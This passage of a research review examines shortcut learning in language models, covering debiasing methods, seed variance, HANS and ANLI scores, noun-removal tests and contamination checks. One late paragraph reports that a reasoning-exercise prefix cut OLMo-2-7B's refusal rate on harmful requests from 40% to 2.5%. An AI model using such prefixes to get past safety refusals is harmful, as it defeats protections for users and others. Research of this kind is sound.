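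These two studies do not show whether debiasing would help a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters. The likely benefit depends on the test. DeBERTa-v3-base already scores 98.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS with ordinary training, so removing a fifth of its errors would add 0.3 points. T5-11B scores about 51% on PAWS-QQP. If debiasing removed between a fifth and a third of T5-11B's errors, as it did for BERT and XLNet, the model would gain 10 to 16 points but still do worse than one that always predicts "not a paraphrase".

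## Do higher scores show that a model relies less on shortcuts?

Higher scores alone do not show that a model relies less on shortcuts. Challenge scores vary by chance between training runs, and they also rise when researchers tune on the challenge set or when a model swaps one shortcut for another. These problems cast less doubt on the gains from larger models than on the gains from debiasing, mainly because larger models improve on many tests at once.

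Researchers still use scores to judge how much a model relies on shortcuts. For example, *DBR* (2025) tests a method that partly masks shortcut words, and cites BERT-base's accuracy on standard and challenge sets as evidence that the model relies less on those words.

### How much do scores vary by chance?

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on HANS pairs where the general overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. On pairs that only swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators"), accuracy ranged from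 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a model learns.

Accuracy on HANS as a whole varies less, because most of the other categories are stable. Zhou and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points over ten seeds for the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. That is still a lot for a test with 30,000 pairs. To find out why, they split the variance of accuracy into two parts:

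$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and $C_i$ is 1 if the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The first part alone would give BERT-base a standard deviation of 0.10 points on HANS, but the actual standard deviation is 1.51 points. The rest comes from the second part, because a model tends to get all the examples from one template right or wrong together. HANS therefore averages out the randomness of training only about as well as 130 unrelated examples would.

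These figures give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose two models' scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level. Each model then needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} + 1$$

runs, where the extra run roughly corrects for having to estimate $\sigma$. The table applies this to a 3-point gain.

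| Score | Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, HANS | Zhou and colleagues | 1.0 | 3 |
| BERT-base, HANS | Zhou and colleagues | 1.5 | 5 |
| BERT-large, HANS | Zhou and colleagues | 1.8 | 7 |
| BERT-base with product of experts, HANS | *Mind the Trade-off* | 2.6 | 13 |
| BERT-base, misleading overlap pairs only | *BERTs of a feather* | 12 | about 250 |

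Five runs are enough to detect a 3-point gain for ordinary BERT-base. With the variation that *Mind the Trade-off* reports for product of experts, five runs are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more. Clark and colleagues also saw large differences between runs on HANS, and suspected that combining two models increases them. Wu and colleagues ran their other HANS experiments five times but did not repeat the ones with product of experts, where repetition may matter most.

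It takes even more runs to show that debiasing helps a large model less than a small one, because both gains are noisy. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, detecting a 2-point difference between the gains takes about 18 runs of each of the four models (large and small, with and without debiasing).

The gains from size are easier to establish. In Zhou and colleagues' ten-seed experiments, BERT-large beats BERT-base on HANS by 10 points, or about 14 standard errors. RoBERTa-large's lead over RoBERTa-base is much smaller in points but is still almost 8 standard errors.

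However, these experiments all start from the same published weights, and pre-training is also partly random. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) uses Winogender, a test of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, to compare copies of BERT pre-trained with different seeds. The copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pre-training seed made no difference. BERT-large's lead on HANS could therefore be partly due to luck in pre-training, but luck is unlikely to explain similar leads in three model families.

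### What goes wrong when researchers tune on the challenge set?

Most challenge sets have no development set, so researchers have no obvious way to choose how long to train or how strongly to debias. In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide because it is often highest without debiasing.

Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, tested focal loss, which needs no bias model. It works like debiased focal loss, except that the weight depends on the main model's own probability for the correct label. Of the six values they tried for the exponent $\gamma$, 5 was best on HANS. It raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 52.2% to 59.5% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 82.7%. A researcher who saw only the MNLI scores would have set $\gamma$ to 0, which is ordinary training. Choosing 5 requires looking at HANS scores, and because those scores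 are noisy, the best of six is likely to be partly luck.

Even this gain depended on when training stopped. Rajič and colleagues had ended each run based on the loss on MNLI validation data. When they trained without early stopping, ordinary training reached 64.8% on HANS and focal loss reached 65.2%, a difference of only 0.4 points. Longer training improved BERT-base's score more than focal loss had with early stopping.

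Zhou and colleagues measured how much selection alone can raise scores. They used 80% of each challenge set to choose among saved copies of BERT-base and tested the chosen copy on the other 20%. Choosing this way instead of on MNLI raised accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS, from 59.9% to 66.0% on the word overlap stress test and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical stress test. If researchers chose a new method's settings this way but not the baseline's, they could report a gain of almost 3 points on HANS even if the method had no effect.

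In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, tuning on the test set did more damage. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a dataset whose training and test parts have different common answers for each question type. If most answers to one type are "yes" in training, most are "no" in the test. Many researchers chose their settings using the test set. This favored models that reversed the training pattern. Simple baselines, including one that picked answers at random, beat the best published methods on some question types.

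HANS is harder to exploit in this way, because half its pairs are entailed and a model that always reversed the heuristic would score 50%. But a model can raise its score on PAWS-QQP just by answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

Training on the challenge set's own templates also produces a high score, but that score is weak evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts. When Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS examples to MNLI, BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 94.2%. Its accuracy on MNLI-hard, which tests for reliance on clues in the hypothesis, rose by only 0.7 points.

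### Does correcting one shortcut make a model worse elsewhere?

A method can reduce reliance on the shortcut it targets and still make a model less robust overall. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* by debiasing BERT-base against word overlap and evaluating it on many other datasets. They also tested larger models with ordinary training. All models in the table were trained on MNLI, and the scores are medians of three runs.

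| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base, product of experts | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 74.7 |
| MNLI pairs that contradict common surface clues | 73.9 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Pairs with misleading combinations of words | 65.4 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Average of four general inference datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
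| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 85.7 |

Product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 7.2 points but lowered it on four of the other challenge sets, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. The individual losses are uncertain, since even the largest amounts to only about 14 pairs in a set of about 370. But example reweighting with the same bias model also lowered all four scores, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

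The gain on antonyms suggests that the debiased model relies less on word overlap. Like the HANS pairs, the antonym pairs share most of their words, but they don't come from the HANS templates.

BERT-large scores about the same on HANS as the debiased BERT-base, and it beats the ordinary BERT-base in every row. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa beat the base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons on adversarial tests, which is the best evidence that the benefit of size doesn't come from fitting one challenge set. But moving from base to large cut errors by similar percentages on the average adversarial test and on MNLI: 12% and 13% for BERT, 17% and 20% for RoBERTa, and 22% and 20% for XLNet. Larger models seem to be better at inference in general, with little sign of extra progress against shortcuts.

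Targeting sentence length did more harm than targeting overlap. Example reweighting raised accuracy on a test of mismatched lengths by 0.4 points but lowered it on HANS from 63.8% to 56.9%. Correcting for overlap, length and hypothesis clues together also failed, with HANS scores of 54.6% and 61.5% for two ways of combining the corrections. An ensemble of three separately debiased models did better, reaching 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, but it takes three times as much computation to run, and an ensemble of three ordinary models would probably also beat a single one.

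### What does a debiased model still represent?

A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a model's internal representation contains. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base with and without debiasing. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on its representations of sentence pairs to predict whether the hypothesis contained only words from the premise. Half of the probe's examples had this property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

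Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily the probe found the information, because a probe may need many examples to reach a high score. They therefore also measured compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe's help:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{probe}}}$$

A value of 1 means the probe doesn't help, and a higher value means the probe learns the property from fewer examples or predicts it more confidently.

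| BERT-base, MNLI | Probe accuracy | Compression | Misleading overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 77.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, small BERT as bias model | 90.9 | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 92.3 | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as bias model | 93.6 | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary one, yet the probe could extract word overlap more easily from each of them. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising its exponent from 1 to 4 also made overlap easier to extract. Debiasing hardly changed how easily probes could extract nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, so it did not make everything easier to extract.

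Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the methods that improved challenge scores most tended to make the shortcut most extractable. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, but this pattern is less certain because each comparison had only six to eight models, too few for any of the correlations to be statistically significant. In models trained on SNLI, confidence regularization made overlap harder to extract and still improved accuracy on HANS, so higher scores don't require the shortcut to become more extractable.

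These results rule out the idea that debiasing works by erasing the shortcut from the representation. They do not show that debiased models use the shortcut more, because a probe detects information whether or not the model's output layer relies on it.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the predictions change. Joshi and colleagues deleted overlap information from RoBERTa-large, and accuracy dropped, which suggests that the model was using that information to get misleading pairs right.

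### Does balancing the training data remove the shortcut?

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, studied individual words that predict a label. In SNLI, for instance, 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and compared its accuracy on test examples where such a word appears with its usual label to its accuracy on those where the label is unusual. They used a permutation test to calculate the probability of a difference at least this large if errors were spread evenly across both groups. For SNLI and QQP, this probability was below $10^{-16}$ in every run.

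They then reweighted the training examples so that thousands of words became less informative about the label. The average imbalance fell by about 30% in SNLI and 70% in QQP. New RoBERTa-large models still favored the words' usual labels ($p \leq 1.2 \times 10^{-5}$). The evidence of bias was weaker than before, but p-values do not measure how much the models' reliance on the words fell.

One likely reason is that balancing the data for single words made it less balanced for word pairs. In SNLI, the average imbalance for word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122, so a model could recover much of the shortcut from them. Reweighting also can't add variety. It can make the 13 unusual "nobody" examples count for more, but it can't create new ones. Pre-training isn't needed to explain the result, because small recurrent networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too.

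The test assumes that examples with usual and unusual labels are equally hard, but Serrano and colleagues point out that examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality, which could explain part of the difference. They did not compare model sizes, but their results show that a model as large as RoBERTa-large can still depend on single words after researchers rebalance its data.

### Does reduced reliance explain the gains in question answering?

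Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured reliance on seven shortcuts in SQuAD. A model might, for example, look for an answer close to words from the question, near the start of the paragraph, or of the type the question asks for. For each shortcut, they split the validation questions into those where it should help and those where it shouldn't, and calculated the share of exact answers in each group. They repeated this on 100 random samples of 800 questions per group to get a range for each score. Their measure, prediction bias, is the distance between the two ranges:

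$$\text{bias} = \max\big(0,\; E_1^{\text{low}} - E_2^{\text{high}},\; E_2^{\text{low}} - E_1^{\text{high}}\big)$$

If a model scored 86% to 90% on one group and 76% to 81% on the other, its bias would be 5 points, the gap between 81% and 86%. Some questions are naturally harder, so people's answers provide a baseline. This mattered mainly for answer length.

Size and pre-training both seemed to reduce bias. BERT-base was the most biased of the models fine-tuned on SQuAD, and the largest drop in bias, 1.2 points on average, was from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large. Models with less bias also tended to do better on other datasets. T5-large was an exception, with the best scores on other datasets but not the lowest bias.

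The results for debiasing were very different. Mikula and colleagues applied three methods to BERT-base, targeting one shortcut at a time. The table gives the change in F1 on three other datasets, averaged over six of the shortcuts. AdversarialQA has questions that people wrote to fool a model, NaturalQuestions has real Google searches, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

| Method | Effect on the targeted bias | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
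|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the rarer group | Consistent reduction | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Learned-mixin | Largest average reduction | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Inconsistent, sometimes an increase | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Reduced reliance on shortcuts does not explain the out-of-distribution gains. Learned-mixin reduced bias most but scored worst on the out-of-distribution datasets. Only confidence regularization improved the average score on them, sometimes while increasing the bias it targeted. When it targeted the distance between the answer and the question's words, average F1 on these datasets rose by 2.8 points, but bias also rose by 1.1. Most of the method's benefit came from NaturalQuestions, and none of the methods helped on AdversarialQA.

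Shortcuts that work on SQuAD can also work on other datasets, so a model may score higher on another dataset because it has learned one of these shortcuts. RoBERTa-large models trained on other question-answering datasets often relied on the same shortcuts. Training on TriviaQA made all seven biases worse, but training on AdversarialQA reduced every bias that was above the human level.

Correcting for one shortcut also tended to increase reliance on the others, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average, depending on the method. Tuning also affected these results. Mikula and colleagues used the distance shortcut to choose the settings for learned-mixin and confidence regularization, and both methods did best on that shortcut.

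Prediction bias is also an imperfect measure, because a model can lower it by getting worse on the easier group. The random samples capture variation between questions but not between training runs, so changes of about one point are weak evidence. The failure of learned-mixin on NaturalQuestions is much too large for variation between runs to matter.

### Which conclusions about size and debiasing survive?

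Larger models do score higher on HANS, by much more than the variation between seeds, and they also improve on tests for other weaknesses. The evidence that they rely less on shortcuts is weaker. That explanation fits the results for BERT and XLNet on HANS and the small reduction in bias in question answering, but most of the improvement looks like better general performance.

The results on HANS and antonyms suggest that debiasing can also produce real gains on the shortcut it targets. Most rankings of debiasing methods on HANS are unreliable, because the differences between methods are often too small to detect with five runs. Gains on one shortcut also don't show that a debiased model is more robust in general, unless it does well on tests for other shortcuts too.

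It is unclear whether these side effects persist in larger models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, Mendelson and Belinkov, and Mikula and colleagues all debiased only BERT-base. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues debiased larger models too, but tested only BERT-base for other shortcuts. A larger model might lose less elsewhere because it has more ways to solve the task, or it might just rely on another shortcut.

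## Do the findings hold for current large language models?

Larger language models still do better on difficult inference tests, but they also still use shortcuts. In a comparison from November 2026, a 32-billion-parameter model was much more accurate on ANLI than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, but the two kept about the same share of their MNLI performance when the nouns were removed. Researchers know much less about debiasing at this scale, though the few results so far show modest gains on HANS.

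### Where does a prompted model get its shortcuts?

People usually prompt current models instead of fine-tuning them. A prompted model has no task training set from which to learn that overlapping words mean entailment. But it may have learned shortcuts in pre-training, it can pick them up from the examples in the prompt, and the benchmark may contain clues that reveal the answer.

One shortcut that models could learn in pre-training is to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy at judging validity rose from 51.9% for Llama 3.2 1B to 64.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The answers of the 1B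 and 3B Llama models matched the believability of the conclusion better than the validity of the argument. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 99.5% accuracy with less than a third as many parameters as the largest Llama.

The examples in a prompt can matter just as much. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 got an average of 61% of the non-entailed pairs right across the three parts of HANS when the prompt contained only instructions. Adding three solved examples from MNLI lowered this to 24%, although accuracy on MNLI rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. With examples from HANS instead, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs was again 61%.

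### Scores on HANS, PAWS and ANLI

Few scores exist for the newest models on HANS, PAWS and Adversarial SQuAD, because developers have largely stopped reporting them. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper included an inference benchmark. They therefore tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and most did poorly on inference without examples in the prompt. With examples, the larger models clearly did better on HANS, MNLI and ANLI, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI's third round.

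Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the MNLI pairs that the largest Llama got wrong and found every one open to interpretation. If the remaining MNLI errors are mostly on pairs with disputed labels, accuracy on MNLI can hardly rise, so almost any progress on a harder test will narrow the gap.

In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 90.5% on HANS with instructions alone, compared with 85.6% on MNLI. Its lowest score on HANS was 73.5%, on non-entailed pairs from the subsequence part. Small models can still do little better than guessing. Google's Gemma 3 1B, released in 2025, scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

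PAWS remained harder. GPT-4 scored 64.2% and GPT-3.5 74.3%, while three sizes of LLaMA 2 scored 49.5%, 50.0% and 52.0%. Several weak models scored within half a point of 50%, which suggests that the sample, unlike PAWS-QQP, had equal numbers of each label. These scores are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones for fine-tuned models.

### Inference without the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on inference pairs from which they had removed information that a human reader would need. Some of these perturbations remove one class of words, such as nouns, so that "The doctor paid the actor" becomes "The paid the". Others keep only certain classes, shuffle the words or delete the premise. They applied 19 perturbations to the four models they ran themselves and a core set of ten to most of the models they accessed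 through online services.

Their main measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

The share of a model's above-chance score that remains when the text is altered is $R = (s_{\text{pert}} - c)/(s_{\text{clean}} - c)$, where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on the altered text and $c$ the score from guessing. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned for comparison, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI when the nouns were removed. With three labels, $c$ is 33.3%, so $R$ is 39.5 divided by 54.5, or 72%. A high $R$ means that a model can find many of the answers without understanding the sentences, which is a weakness in the benchmark.

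Raw accuracy can understate what a model retains, because altered text pushes some models towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs. Where they had the models' scores for each answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting the answer's average score over all $N$ items:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k \Big(s_{ik} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} s_{jk}\Big)$$

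The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MNLI from 22% to 49%. The table shows clean accuracy and retention without nouns, and the ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. The RoBERTa row uses RoBERTa-base for MNLI and, for ANLI, the RoBERTa-large model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy | MNLI retained | ANLI retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
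| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

The two OLMo 3 models are the cleanest test of size because they share their training data. The larger model makes 21% fewer errors than the smaller one on ANLI but only 4% fewer on MNLI, so the gap between the two tests narrows from 37 points to 28. Size helps much more here than in most of the BERT and RoBERTa results, though part of this result may reflect the disputed labels that hold down MNLI scores.

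Without nouns, the larger model keeps only slightly more of its performance than the smaller one. It keeps 70% rather than 68% on MNLI, and 19% rather than 14% on ANLI, where most of the difference comes from the second round. All the systems that answer without reasoning first, including the much smaller RoBERTa, keep 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. How much performance a model keeps therefore depends more on the benchmark than on the model's size.

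High retention does not prove that a model uses superficial clues when the sentences are complete. A larger model could understand the complete pair and use the clues only when the nouns are removed. MNLI accuracy alone can't distinguish such a model from one that always uses the clues.

### Have the models memorized the tests?

A large language model's pre-training data may have included MNLI or ANLI, a problem known as contamination. If the model could match the damaged items to the originals, it could still reproduce their labels from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for contamination effects in several ways and found no link between exposure and retention.

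The most direct check was a search of OLMo's public training text for 13-word sequences from the test items. It found premises from 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but from only 21% of MNLI items. Those ANLI rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so this mostly shows that the training text included the source articles. Matches for long hypotheses would be better evidence of exposure to the test itself, but the search found only 1% to 4% of them on either benchmark. If memorization explained retention, retention should be higher on ANLI than on MNLI, but it is much lower.

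They then compared items whose premises appeared in the training text with items whose premises did not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. They also hid a content word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B predict it. The model recovered 29% of the words for MNLI and a similar share, 27% to 34%, for ANLI.

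These checks can miss paraphrased copies. They also used OLMo 2's training text as a stand-in for OLMo 3's, and nobody outside the companies can search the data behind GPT-4o or Grok. But Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two Llama-style models they trained from scratch. Their models scored almost the same on whole benchmarks as on items with little or no text in the training data. For HANS, they found almost no overlapping text.

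Clues in the hypothesis explain the results better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-based classifier on MNLI hypotheses without their premises. It got 54.3% of the test items right. When the nouns were missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the others. The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, a change that removes "not", "no" and "never". OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B followed the same pattern, but GPT-4o lost more on the items the classifier got right, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference.

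### New items that no model has seen

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new inference pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions to its crowdworkers, and the other avoided known clues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose intended label the volunteers agreed with. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid clues and 52 taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

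The table shows the share of performance that each model retained on the first two groups.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: without clues | Nouns and verbs only: MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
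| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Every model retained more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing than when the small words that carry the clues were missing. Memorization can't explain this, because the models had never seen the pairs. The result also shows that GPT-4o and the other hosted models can exploit clues in the hypothesis, even though they showed little sign of doing so on MNLI itself.

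But clues account for only part of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. When nouns were removed from the pairs written to avoid clues, the models still kept 37% to 57% of their performance, well above most of the ANLI figures. Those pairs are much easier than ANLI, since every model got at least 93% of them right in their original form. ANLI's greater difficulty probably explains much of the remaining difference.

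The hypotheses without clues are also longer than the MNLI-style ones, and the word-based classifier still gets 41.9% of them right, above the 33% expected from guessing. It gets 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs right, so their clues are stronger than those in MNLI. Most pairs have only one volunteer's label.

A model can also do well on damaged text because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the passages that contain the evidence. Five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without premises. The questions contained few clues to the answers, so the models probably used medical knowledge.

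### Does reasoning before answering help?

Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, and its results look different. It was more accurate on ANLI than on MNLI, and when nouns were removed, it retained similar shares on both, 38% and 43%. This could mean reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's clues.

The evidence for this is thin. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok on only 400 items per task, so its MNLI retention is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way. They also had to score it on its raw answers, the method that made DeepSeek-V4-Pro look less robust than it was. They write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3, also scored on raw answers, retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, which is less than twice as much. On the new pairs, Grok showed the same preference for MNLI's style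 as the other models.

Longer reasoning can even make models rely more on shortcuts. In a task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted grades from data that included misleading features. All the Claude models tested, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt removed the problem.

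### Do larger models take more shortcuts from a prompt?

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, reported that the findings hold. They gave models prompts containing four solved examples and planted a shortcut by adding a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They then added the same text to test items with a different label, which a model that had learned the shortcut would get wrong.

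The table averages their results for Meta's OPT models on four datasets, three on sentiment and one on offensive language.

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | With misleading word | With misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 75.3 (−8.8) | 54.5 (−29.6) |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 77.3 (−5.4) | 51.9 (−30.9) |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 77.4 (−9.4) | 57.3 (−29.5) |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 71.1 (−18.9) | 57.1 (−32.9) |

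The support for a general trend is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only the largest model's drop stands out with the misleading word, and the drops barely differ with the misleading sentence, where the largest model is still more accurate than the two smallest. Tang and colleagues also found a much bigger drop for GPT-2 large than for GPT-2 base, but the base model's ordinary accuracy was already near chance, at 50% to 52% on tasks with two labels, so it had little room to fall.

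Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the shortcuts in HANS. The next table gives their results for chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion, in that order. The HANS figures are averages over its three parts.

| Model and prompt | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, instructions only | 42.1 → 54.3 → 57.7 | 70.1 → 98.2 → 68.8 | 37.3 → 16.3 → 43.1 | 53.7 → 57.3 → 56.0 |
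| LLaMA 2, three MNLI examples | 40.2 → 59.1 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 92.4 → 99.8 | 56.0 → 24.3 → 2.8 | 57.3 → 58.4 → 51.3 |
| LLaMA 2, step-by-step reasoning | 48.0 → 56.3 → 60.3 | 65.8 → 55.4 → 72.0 | 40.7 → 57.7 → 46.6 | 53.3 → 56.5 → 59.3 |
| LLaMA 3, instructions only | 62.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 92.6 | 59.2 → 49.3 | 71.5 → 71.0 |
| LLaMA 3, step-by-step reasoning | 65.3 → 79.0 | 58.6 → 73.9 | 80.1 → 76.3 | 69.4 → 75.1 |

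LLaMA 2 gets steadily worse on the non-entailed pairs as model size increases, but only when the prompt contains examples. The smallest model scores just 40% on MNLI, which is close to guessing, so its higher score on the non-entailed pairs doesn't show understanding. With instructions alone, the largest LLaMA 2 does best on these pairs, which contradicts the claim that larger models use the shortcuts more.

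The LLaMA 3 results are more convincing because both sizes can do the task. With instructions alone, the larger model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 10 points lower, mostly because of the constituent subset, where accuracy falls from 40% to 11%. When the models reason step by step, most of that loss disappears and the larger model does better overall. Larger models may pick up patterns from a prompt more readily, including misleading ones, but these experiments don't show that they depend more on shortcuts in general.

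### Shortcuts that survive scale

Fine-tuning can still create new shortcuts in models with billions of parameters. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's sequence of parts of speech and its subject area. A model that has learned to link the sequence in "Where is Paris located?" with geography may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

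To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organizations and creative works, with different sentence patterns for each area. They then asked the models about one area using a pattern from another.

| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 |

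Model size didn't reduce the drop. This fits Tu and colleagues' account, in which size helps models learn from counterexamples. The fine-tuning data contained none, because each pattern always appeared with the same area.

Shaib and colleagues also report the effect in models they did not train. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with reworded prompts fell from 69% for familiar patterns to 36% for unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so some of the drop comes from how they defined familiarity. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on the dataset, and they tested no reasoning models.

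The same weakness can affect safety. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the requests began with a phrase typical of reasoning exercises. A phrase typical of mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate to 48%, so the effect depends on the phrase.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied shortcuts that make a model confidently wrong about facts. They invented 20,000 people and gave each surname a typical birthplace, employer and so on. Each person had the typical attribute for their surname with probability $\rho$, and a random one otherwise. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on facts about some of these people, and trained them to answer "I don't know" about people they hadn't seen. As $\rho$ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had seen and guessed more often about the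 others. Increasing model size did not reduce these effects.

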